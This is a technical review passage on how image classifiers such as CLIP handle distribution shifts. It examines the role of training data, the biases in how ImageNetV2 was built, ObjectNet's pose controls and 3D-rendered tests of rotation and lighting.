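CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than the best specialised models, so an obvious next step is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. This may partly explain why extra data helped so little on ImageNetV2 in the 2020 testbed, since some of the models there had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

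A related experiment gives some idea of what a web-trained model learns from ImageNet photographs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a small CLIP model on LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned pictures. They trained a second copy from scratch on the same collection plus ImageNet's training photographs, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by its class name.

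| Test set | LAION-200M | LAION-200M plus ImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 62.12% | 68.66% | +6.54 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.16% | 59.70% | +5.54 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.68% | 23.33% | +1.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.61% | 50.21% | +1.60 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.63% | 72.90% | +0.27 |
| ObjectNet | 44.80% | 43.99% | −0.81 |

The ImageNet photographs make up only about half a percent of the enlarged collection. Adding them raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6.5 points and on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection process, by nearly as much. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell slightly, probably by chance, since ObjectNet scores in the same study differ by up to 1.5 points between nearly identical training sets. But a 6.5-point gain in standard accuracy would normally bring a clear gain on ObjectNet, so the model's effective robustness on that set must have fallen.

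### Captions, prompts and the loss function

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model in several ways, any of which might explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images (the training distribution), the captions, the wording of the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (the training objective that separates matching from mismatched pairs). They concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness.

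Isolating the effect of captions required a set of photographs with both captions and class labels. No suitable set existed, so ImageNet-Captions was built by pairing 463,622 photographs from the standard ImageNet training set with the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written on Flickr. This text could be retrieved because much of ImageNet comes from Flickr, and an old release of the full collection lists the web address of every image. The text includes the class name in 94% of cases.

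Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the pictures and their captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the pictures and their labels. The CLIP model was much less accurate, scoring 31.5% on ImageNet against the classifier's 48.7%. On most of the natural test sets, however, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to test-set accuracy, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Giving their model the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but added no effective robustness.

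They also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a web collection of 14.8 million captioned pictures that makes CLIP models robust. A network first learned from the pictures alone through SimCLR, which trains it to recognise two edited versions of one picture as a pair. They then used a simple text search to find ImageNet class names in the captions, and discarded every picture whose caption matched no class or more than one. The network learned to classify the remaining pictures, about 1.7 million.

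This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. The first model's labels still came from the captions, but matching a word such as "church" is much simpler than learning language.

Fang and colleagues ruled out prompts as the source of CLIP's robustness by trying more than a hundred variations on a trained model, with different templates, synonyms and random words around the class name. Some variations raised $\rho$, but only because they lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. To rule out the contrastive loss, they tested networks trained on ImageNet images with contrastive methods such as SimCLRv2 and SwAV, and found little or no effective robustness.

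They examined the number of images least. They relied on the earlier finding that cutting ImageNet down leaves $\rho$ unchanged, and the doubts about that finding apply here too, since CLIP's training set is hundreds of times larger than ImageNet. Later results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues ease these doubts somewhat. Removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M halved its size and lowered a small CLIP model's score by at most one point on any of six test sets. When they cut the collection to the 100 million images most similar to those test sets, the model still roughly matched the original scores.

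Two CLIP models have the same architecture, almost the same standard accuracy (about 63%) and about 400 million training pictures each. OpenAI's model, trained on a private collection, scores 31.4% on ImageNet-A, while the one trained on LAION-400M scores 21.6%. On the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION model leads by 49.4% to 42.3%. Since dataset size and standard accuracy are so similar, these differences most likely come from the content of the two collections. Calling either model "robust" is also too broad, because each leads on only one of the two tests.

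Whether captions improve robustness is less settled than the title of the paper by Fang and colleagues suggests. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues, as its title indicates, that they do. The models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions classified at most about half of ImageNet correctly, so their experiment could have missed an effect that appears only in stronger models. Fang and colleagues do credit captions with an indirect role, because a varied dataset is much easier to assemble when nobody has to label the pictures consistently.

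### Pictures that resemble the test set

CLIP may be robust because it was trained on web pictures like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the drawings that had a near-exact copy in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

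They tested this explanation by removing the suspicious pictures and training again. To measure similarity, they used the image network of another CLIP model, which gives pictures with similar content and style similar outputs. Write $s(t,x)$ for the similarity between a test image $t$ and a training image $x$. The closest that ImageNet comes to $t$ is

$$s_{\max}(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$$

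and they deleted from LAION-200M every picture $x$ with $s(t,x) > s_{\max}(t)$ for any test image $t$. Suppose a test drawing of a toucan has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. Every web picture with a higher similarity to that drawing then goes. What remains of the web collection is no closer to the test set than ImageNet is, although it is still more than a hundred times larger.

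All the models below trained on LAION-200M plus ImageNet, less the deleted pictures:

| Deleted pictures | Number | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21% | 72.90% | 59.70% | 43.99% |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.78% | 69.35% | 59.52% | 44.12% |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.92% | 69.48% | 59.60% | 45.08% |
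| Too close to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 50.14% | 72.82% | 59.37% | 43.73% |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.12% | 67.88% | 58.61% | 44.39% |

Deleting near-copies of the test images from the training data lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 points on ImageNet-R. The model still classified 44.78% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings correctly, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same standard accuracy would be expected to get only about 14% right. Near-copies therefore explain a small part of the lead, and about 30 points remain.

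On ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 there was little to delete, because these sets are about as similar to ImageNet as they are to LAION. By this measure, CLIP's results on them can't come from an unusual number of close matches in its training data. However, the measure was built to capture content and style, and it is unclear how strongly it responds to the angle of a chair or the direction of the light. A web photograph of a different chair lying on its side might not count as close to an ObjectNet photograph, but it could still have helped the model recognize chairs in that position.

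### Training on photographs alone

The pruning left a similar problem with drawings. It removed pictures that closely resembled a test drawing of a dog, but kept other pictures of dogs and many drawings of cats, from which a model could learn how drawings work in general. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned collection still consisted of renditions. They call this *domain contamination* to distinguish it from contamination by copies of particular test images.

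To sort the whole LAION web collection into natural images and renditions, researchers first labelled 19,000 of its pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and used the rest to choose and check them, setting the threshold so that 98% of the accepted pictures in the validation set were correct. This produced about 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way because these were also mixed. At least 5% of ImageNet-R, for example, were natural images.

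They then trained CLIP models on equally large collections. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The photographs group contains ObjectNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and two other test sets.

| Training set, 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

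Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional drop was nearly the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions. Renditions made up only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample, which also contained many ambiguous pictures, but that was enough to bring accuracy on renditions close to 40%.

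This changes the reading of the 2023 experiment, because most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings came from training on other drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that a CLIP model's performance drops to about the level of ImageNet models when it is trained on one domain, and that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation. The conclusion is a little strong, since models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to do well on renditions, so they had learned something useful from the photographs. But the main result agrees well with Taori and colleagues' finding that networks mostly became robust only to the corruptions they had trained on.

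The result is very different on test sets of photographs. CLIP trained only on photographs had about the same average effective robustness across ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A as CLIP trained on the full mixture. CLIP's robustness on real photographs therefore does not come from the drawings and paintings in its training data, which is more encouraging for anyone concerned with lighting and pose.

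The cause of that robustness is still uncertain. LAION-Natural presumably contains many objects at odd angles and in poor light, which this study did not remove. Removing them would require a classifier for pose or lighting, like the one the 2024 study had for texture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other domains, but they also expect some domains to be hard to define clearly enough to label. If the findings do hold for pose and lighting, a CLIP model trained only on upright, well-lit objects would lose much of its advantage on ObjectNet.

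Part of the advantage may also have nothing to do with varied photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report similar effective robustness on photographs for all the models they trained on LAION subsets, including one trained only on renditions. A model trained on cartoons and paintings has had little chance to learn how real objects look in a dim kitchen, but its ImageNet score is low for its general ability, which by itself raises $\rho$.

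### Models that have only ImageNet to learn from

Web-scale training has narrowed the gap on real photographs but has not closed it in any of these studies. The large CLIP model of 2021 still loses 6 points on ImageNetV2, where people lose almost nothing, and the small CLIP models misclassify more than half of ObjectNet. Newer and larger encoders may well do better, but higher scores would be hard to interpret because, as web collections grow, it becomes less clear that any public test set is still a distribution shift for models trained on them.

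These results are mostly discouraging for models restricted to ImageNet. Adding captions, switching to a contrastive loss, or changing the number of images or classes left such models on the baseline trend. A practitioner who can use a web-trained model such as CLIP probably should, if the aim is to recognise paintings or household objects. But training techniques can still help when the training set is fixed. DeepAugment with AugMix made networks much more robust on ImageNet-R without any new photographs.

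Augmentation also changes the images a network learns from, so it is less of an alternative to data than the argument implies. If the texture explanation is right, DeepAugment's scrambled surfaces and LAION's cartoons and embroidery help on ImageNet-R for the same reason. Editing training images to show a chair from underneath might also help on ObjectNet, but none of the experiments with web data tested such an edit.

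## Do the real-photograph test sets measure lighting and pose?

Taori and colleagues list lighting among the natural changes a classifier must cope with. But none of their seven natural shifts isolates lighting, and only ObjectNet varies pose on purpose. The table shows how each test differs from ImageNet. "Selection frequency" is the share of crowd workers who agree that a photograph shows its intended class.

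| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | What the collectors controlled | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | The photographs and the people who checked them | Image source, upload period, search terms, selection frequency | Pose, lighting, object size, background |
| ObjectNet | Object rotation, camera viewpoint, room | Random choice of all three | Lighting, clutter, camera quality, the particular object |
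| Video sets, anchor frames | Video instead of photographs | Classes, in 30 and 24 broad groups | Pose, lighting, blur, compression |
| Video sets, worst frames | Small changes between neighbouring frames | The scene, and how alike the frames look to people | Small changes in pose, position, lighting and blur |
| ImageNet-A | Only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Classes | Anything that can make a picture hard |

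Most of the argument about whether these tests are any good concerns ImageNetV2, the lead example in the 2020 study, and ObjectNet.

### How ImageNetV2 came about

To repeat ImageNet's quality check, Recht and colleagues showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidate pictures from Flickr and asked them to select every picture of a given class. At least ten workers judged each candidate. Every grid also included at least six pictures from the original validation set, so the same workers supplied selection frequencies for both old and new pictures.

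From the one pool of candidates they built three test sets, each with ten pictures per class:

| Version | How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Any picture with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
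| TopImages | The pictures that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original photographs averaged 0.71. "ImageNetV2" normally means MatchedFrequency, the version on which models lose 11 to 14 points. A model's accuracy on this version is roughly 1.11 times its ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scores 76% on ImageNet would score about 64%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that models lose accuracy on the new photographs because these are slightly harder. The three versions of the test set support this: accuracy varies by about 14 points between them, although all contain correctly labelled pictures from the same pool. Another possible cause was overfitting, since researchers had been tuning models against the same validation photographs for years. In that case the newest models, which have had the most tuning, should gain less and less on the new photographs,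 but each extra point on ImageNet brings 1.11 points there.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?", which introduced ImageNetV2, does not establish what makes a picture harder to classify. It mentions object size, unusual poses and filters such as sepia as possibilities, but tests none of them. The link between ImageNetV2 and pose is therefore a guess, and the paper does not mention lighting as a possible cause.

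The close fit of the baseline trend on ImageNetV2 doesn't help to identify the cause. Recht and colleagues show this with a simple model in which every picture has a single difficulty and every classifier a single skill. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a classifier with skill $s$ has an accuracy of

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

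where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two test sets with different values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ then give a perfectly straight line on the probit scale, whatever it is that makes the pictures difficult. They don't claim that this is the true explanation, but a straight line is clearly possible without any particular change in pose, light or anything else.

### How noisy votes made the new photographs harder

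The new photographs were supposed to match the old ones in selection frequency, which should have kept the difficulty about the same. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in this matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020).

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many workers in general would select a picture. If the true figure is 75%, the ten votes might easily come out at six or nine. These errors average out to zero for any one picture, but not across pictures chosen by their votes. The Flickr pool contains many doubtful pictures, while the ImageNet photographs have already passed a quality check. The same high score is therefore more likely to be too high for a Flickr picture and too low for an ImageNet photograph. Matching the two sets by score pairs ImageNet photographs with Flickr pictures that are, on average, worse.

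Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time (about one in a thousand), those coins have the same record as the rigged ones. Another ten flips would reveal the difference, but studying the first ten more closely would not. For the same reason, the selection frequencies that Recht and colleagues had used for matching looked fine afterwards.

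In a simplified version of the problem, the true selection frequencies follow a distribution $p_1$ for ImageNet and $p_{\text{flickr}}$ for the candidates, which are the beta distributions $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$. With $n$ votes per picture, the matched set follows

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1 + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}$$

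With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes, only 71% of this mixture has the intended distribution, and the other 29% looks like the unfiltered pool. Forty votes would raise the 71% to 91%, but no finite number of votes removes the bias completely.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes on every ImageNetV2 picture and on a subset of the original photographs. The originals averaged 85.2% and the new pictures 80.7%, whereas the new pictures had been two points ahead in the first round. Both averages were higher than in the first round, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. They found signs of the same bias in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the votes causes part of the drop.

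To correct the drop, they worked out how accurate each model is on ImageNetV2 pictures at every level of selection frequency, then averaged those accuracies according to how common each level is among the original photographs:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_{k=0}^{40} P_1\!\left(\tfrac{k}{40}\right) A_2\!\left(\tfrac{k}{40}\right)$$

Here $P_1$ is the share of original photographs with $k$ votes out of 40, and $A_2$ is the model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 pictures with that many votes. This adjustment alone reduces the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still somewhat noisy, so they also tried two ways of removing the remaining bias. The jackknife, which estimates the bias from how much the result changes when one vote is left out, gives a drop of 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and the accuracies, while modeling the noise in the votes,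 gives a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

The 3.6 figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but even the crude correction accounts for half of the drop. Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 seems to come from pictures that crowd workers were less sure about.

This correction might also remove some of the effect of pose and lighting. A worker scanning a grid for thrones will presumably skip a few seen from behind or in deep shadow. If so, some of the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency would be due to pose or lighting. Their analysis can't separate these causes because it reduces each picture to one number.

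### How people do on the same photographs

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) found that people are about equally accurate on ImageNetV2 and the original ImageNet set, a result that Taori and colleagues cite. This suggests that the ImageNetV2 photographs are not simply harder. A classifier that recognised objects as well as people do would therefore lose very little accuracy on them.

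This contradicts Engstrom and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A photograph that crowd workers rarely pick out of a grid of 48 can still be easy to identify for someone who looks at it carefully.

Some of the accuracy drop on these test sets may also come from scoring rather than from lighting or pose. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even when it shows a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse on it. Under ordinary scoring, a model that answers "keyboard" when the official label is "mouse" is marked wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes the scoring that Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues recommend, which leaves out problematic images and accepts any label that reviewers marked as correct or unclear. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the ImageNetV2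 drop to photographs with more than one valid label, which are more common there than in the original set. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which relabelled ImageNetV2 and tested 57 models, accuracy was consistently higher on photographs with only one valid label.

None of these explanations makes the photographs easier to classify. A model could in principle still recover all 11.7 points, so a robustness technique that recovers none of them has failed, but it isn't clear that the failure has much to do with pose or lighting.

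A NeurIPS reviewer wanted Taori and colleagues to lead with ObjectNet instead of ImageNetV2. The reviewer argued that ObjectNet has a very different design and that, in the concurrent study by Djolonga and colleagues, results on it had the weakest correlation with results on other benchmarks. The reviewer was right as far as pose is concerned, because ImageNetV2 was an attempt to change as little as possible and is therefore poorly suited to measuring the effect of turning an object over.

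### How workers posed the objects in ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues needed thousands of workers to hold objects, such as teapots, at particular angles. They did not show the workers example pictures, which might have influenced which teapot, for instance, a worker chose. Their phone app instead displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the box from its usual position into the required one, and a second showed where to hold the camera. The box then stayed on the screen as an overlay while the worker lined up the object with it.

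The app chose at random from 50 rotations, three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side) and four kinds of room. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation. Pose is still partly tied to class, because some objects are hard to balance on one corner. Workers placed clothes and other soft objects with the correct side facing the camera, but did not otherwise control how they lay.

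In other ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually near the middle and little or nothing is in front of it. Barbu and colleagues still found that six ImageNet models, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. They attribute this drop to the controls on rotation, viewpoint and background. They support this by reporting that further training on ObjectNet pictures brought only small gains, but that result doesn't rule out another lasting difficulty, such as clutter.

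TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the gaps that Barbu and colleagues found within ObjectNet: 20% depending on rotation, 15% on viewpoint and 15% on background. These gaps are the best evidence that ObjectNet measures pose, since the photographs come from the same workers, homes and phones. They also suggest that it measures much else. If the rotation gap is the difference between the easiest and hardest rotations, models score at most 20 points above their ObjectNet average on objects in the easiest rotation, which would still be at least 20 points below their ImageNet accuracy. Viewpoint, which is also part of pose, could explain some of the remainder, but so could the room and any other difference between photographs taken in workers' homes and those on Flickr.

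### What cropping recovers

ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, while an ObjectNet picture may show a banana on a kitchen counter among cups and plates. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that this difference was a serious flaw in the comparison, because Barbu and colleagues had tested models built to name single objects on whole cluttered scenes. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and tested six models on the boxed areas alone.

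Using his own code, he found that cropping raised every model's accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on the banana class, one of the easiest after cropping, rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. But his code gave lower scores on the uncropped scenes than Barbu and colleagues had published, and he couldn't check why because their code wasn't available. Compared with their published scores, cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points of the 40-to-45-point drop.

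That leaves a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. Borji expected their code to do better on the boxes than his did, and estimated that even a 30-point gain would leave a gap of at least 15. This is a rough extrapolation, since subtracting 30 from the published drop gives 10 to 15. The comparison also slightly favors the cropped pictures, because nobody cropped the ImageNet photographs, some of which are cluttered too.

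Cropping removes the background and makes the object larger, but an upside-down chair stays upside down, so pose can account for some of the remaining gap. Borji noticed other possible causes while drawing the boxes, such as objects half hidden by the hand holding them, strange examples of a class, easily confused classes (bath towel and dish towel, for instance) and some wrong labels. He also thought people would struggle to recognize some of the objects, including a tennis racket and a shovel. Barbu and colleagues had reported human accuracy of about 95% from a pilot study, but Borji points out that people in that study named the objects in a scene, which is a different task from naming one isolated object.

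*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) suggests that the drop might come merely from ImageNet models having been trained on pictures of single objects. The paper's own numbers and a later test by Borji make this hard to accept as the full explanation. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) tested two object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, on ObjectNet pictures from 29 classes. Both detectors had been trained on COCO, a collection of busy everyday scenes, so their training should have included clutter. Their average precision, a score out of 100, still fell from 51.2 to 23.9 and from 49.1 to 20.3. Borji attributes this partly to odd viewpoints and backgrounds. The scores may exaggerate the problem, though, because he marked only one object per picture, and a detector that correctly found a second one might have lost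 points for it.

### What a weak correlation can show about pose

Robustness to corruptions correlates only weakly (0.24) with robustness to the new photographs in ImageNetV2. These photographs are slightly harder than ImageNet's, for reasons nobody has fully identified. The correlation supports almost no conclusion about pose, because the new photographs came from the same website, the same years and the same kind of search as ImageNet's, and probably show objects such as chairs in much the same positions.

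The correlation of about zero on ObjectNet is better evidence, since pose varies there and has a large effect on accuracy. If training on noise and blur made models much better at recognising objects from unusual angles, some sign of it should have appeared in this test. But Taori and colleagues used overall accuracy, which combines the effects of pose with those of clutter, small objects and unusual-looking objects, and this can hide a moderate relation.

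Suppose that pose accounts for a quarter of the variation in models' effective robustness on ObjectNet, and that the rest is unrelated to robustness to corruptions. A correlation of 0.6 between robustness to corruptions and robustness to pose would then appear as 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3 on the whole test set. With around 116 models, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is at least 0.18 either way. A true correlation of 0.6 would therefore probably have been visible, but one of 0.3 would have shrunk to 0.15 and could easily have gone unnoticed. The quarter is an invented figure, and if pose's share were smaller, even stronger correlations could be missed.

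Barbu and colleagues recorded the requested rotation and viewpoint for every picture, so one could in principle isolate the effect of rotation better by measuring how much accuracy each model loses between easy and hard rotations. Clutter and unusual objects would be roughly equally common in both groups.

### Why the same argument fails for lighting

ObjectNet has no record of the lighting in each picture. Barbu and colleagues left control of lighting to future versions. The pictures were taken in ordinary homes with ordinary phones, so the light surely varies, and Borji mentions a printer that is hard to make out in dim light and a hammer that looks different under the shadow of another object. But none of this shows how many pictures are dim, or whether the light comes from a window or a desk lamp.

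Photographs from the web are unlikely to fill this gap, because people seldom share badly lit ones. *OOWL500* (2021), which introduced a set of object pictures taken by drone, therefore argues for returning to the laboratory, where researchers can control pose, distance and lighting direction.

A large improvement in poor light could leave ObjectNet's overall score almost unchanged. If one picture in twenty were badly lit, and a training method raised accuracy on those pictures by 20 points, overall accuracy would rise by only one point. The near-zero correlation on ObjectNet therefore doesn't show whether corruption training helps a lot in poor light or not at all.

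## Changes of pose and viewpoint tested directly

ObjectNet varies pose together with clutter, background and the choice of object. To measure the effect of pose alone, researchers mostly use 3D computer models of objects. They render each object at many angles and keep the rest of the scene the same. These renderings are neither edited copies of existing images nor real photographs, so they don't fit the usual categories of synthetic and natural shift.

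### Why turning an object differs from editing its picture

Suppose a camera stands at a distance $d$ from the centre of an object. A point on the object lies $X$ to the side of the centre, $Y$ above it and $Z$ behind it, as seen from the camera. A simple camera records that point in the picture at

$$x = \frac{fX}{d+Z}, \qquad y = \frac{fY}{d+Z}$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. Now rotate the object in the image plane, like the hand of a clock, by an angle $\varphi$. The point's new horizontal position is

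$$x' = x\cos\varphi - y\sin\varphi$$

The old picture contains both $x$ and $y$, so a program can work out where every visible point goes.

Rotation in depth is different. If the object turns by an angle $\theta$ around its vertical axis, like a chair on a turntable, the same point moves to

$$x' = \frac{f\,(X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta)}{d - X\sin\theta + Z\cos\theta}$$

This depends on $Z$, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Even a program that knew the depth of every visible point could not finish the job, because the turn also reveals surfaces that the camera could not see before. A photograph of the front of a television contains no pixels showing the sockets on its back. In general, then, nobody can compute the new picture from the old one without knowing or guessing the object's full shape. (A plain ball is an exception, since it looks much the same from every side.)

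Rotating a photograph also differs somewhat from tipping over the object in it, because the usual edit turns the whole scene. When a real chair falls on its side, the floor and walls stay upright.

### How often classifiers fail on turned objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles, against a plain grey background. To check that an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, could recognize renderings, they first tested it on 36 common views of each object. It classified 83.2% of these correctly, slightly more than for ImageNet photographs. They then rendered three million pictures of each object at random angles, positions and distances within the camera's view. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of its pictures. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella.

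The 3.09% figure reflects distance and position as well as rotation, because many of the random placements made the object very small or cut part of it off. However, when the researchers repeated the procedure with three footballs, the classifier's error was only 4% or 5%. Distance and position therefore can't explain most of the failures, unless footballs are unusually easy to recognise when small. The classifier's error was near 50% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, but its wrong answers were often reasonable, such as "golf ball".

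In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues took, for each object, 100 poses that the classifier had recognised, then changed one factor at a time, trying 100 random values for each.

| What changed | Median failure rate | Smallest change that caused an error, median |
|---|---|---|
| Turn around the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Tip forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Tip sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.2° |
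| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Yaw reduces accuracy less than pitch or roll does, perhaps because photographs on the web show vehicles from most sides but rarely standing on end. A yaw of about ten degrees could still make a correct classification wrong.

Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence fooled AlexNet too. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses anyway. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled YOLOv3, even though it recognised 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly.

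They also varied the brightness of the light, which made little difference to accuracy. For the median object, the largest gap between any two light levels was 2.3 percentage points. But accuracy was only around 3% to begin with, so poor light could not have lowered it much.

The failures occur with real objects as well as renderings. The researchers filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and Inception-v3 recognised all four in ordinary poses but misclassified them from unusual angles.

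In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on far more objects. From their collection of over 800,000 three-dimensional models, they used about 47,000 that people had sorted into 1,156 categories. They rendered each object from 12 random angles and had CLIP models classify the pictures into these categories without further training. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network classified 21.4% of the pictures correctly, but it recognised 43.9% of the objects from at least one of the 12 angles.

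Deitke and colleagues treat the second figure, the share of objects recognised from at least one of 12 angles, as a stand-in for accuracy on an object's usual pose, and conclude that performance falls sharply from unusual angles. The stand-in is rough, because one lucky guess in 12 counts as success and the 12 angles may not include the usual one. The two figures are more useful together. An accuracy of 21.4% means the model was correct on an average of 2.6 views per object. Since all the correct views belong to 43.9% of the objects, the model recognised those objects from an average of about 5.9 angles. It failed on the other 56% from every angle, which suggests that many of its errors have some cause besides pose, such as an odd-looking object or two categories that are hard to tell apart.

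The largest model tested, trained on two billion LAION images, classified 32.3% of views correctly and recognised 50.1% of objects at least once. By the same calculation, it recognised those objects from about 7.7 of 12 angles on average. More data and a larger network therefore seem to make recognition steadier across angles, but even this model missed about a third of the views of objects it could recognise.

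### Pose compared with size, background and the colour of light

Neither of these studies shows whether pose is especially hard for classifiers or just one of many changes that reduce their accuracy. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) compared pose with four other factors on the same objects in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They rendered 50 objects in each of 54 classes against real photographic backgrounds, producing about 7 million images. One set of images varied a single factor, another varied two, and a third varied all five.

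The researchers took 11 pretrained models, including ResNet-50s, vision transformers and CLIP, and trained them further to classify objects in one standard setting, once by training only a new final layer and once by fine-tuning the whole network. They then tested the models on new objects, first in the standard setting and then with one factor changed. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

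| Factor changed | Only the final layer trained | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position in the picture | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Pose changes reduce accuracy about twice as much as background changes, the next most harmful factor. Every fine-tuned model lost between 46 and 57 points, so neither network type nor training method made much difference.

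The lighting condition changes only the hue of a spotlight, not its brightness or direction. This barely affected most of the models, but the masked autoencoder (MAE), which had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, lost 14.6 points after fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that MAE relies more on colour and background because reconstructing a picture requires both.

To explain the rest of the table, Ibrahim and colleagues say they think models resist the changes that ordinary image edits can approximate and fail on those that require moving the object itself. A colour edit imitates coloured light fairly well, and shifting a picture sideways imitates a change of position, but no simple pixel edit imitates a new pose or a change in the object's size against a fixed background. This explanation fits the geometry and all five rows, but they proposed it after seeing the results.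 Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without the colour and position edits.

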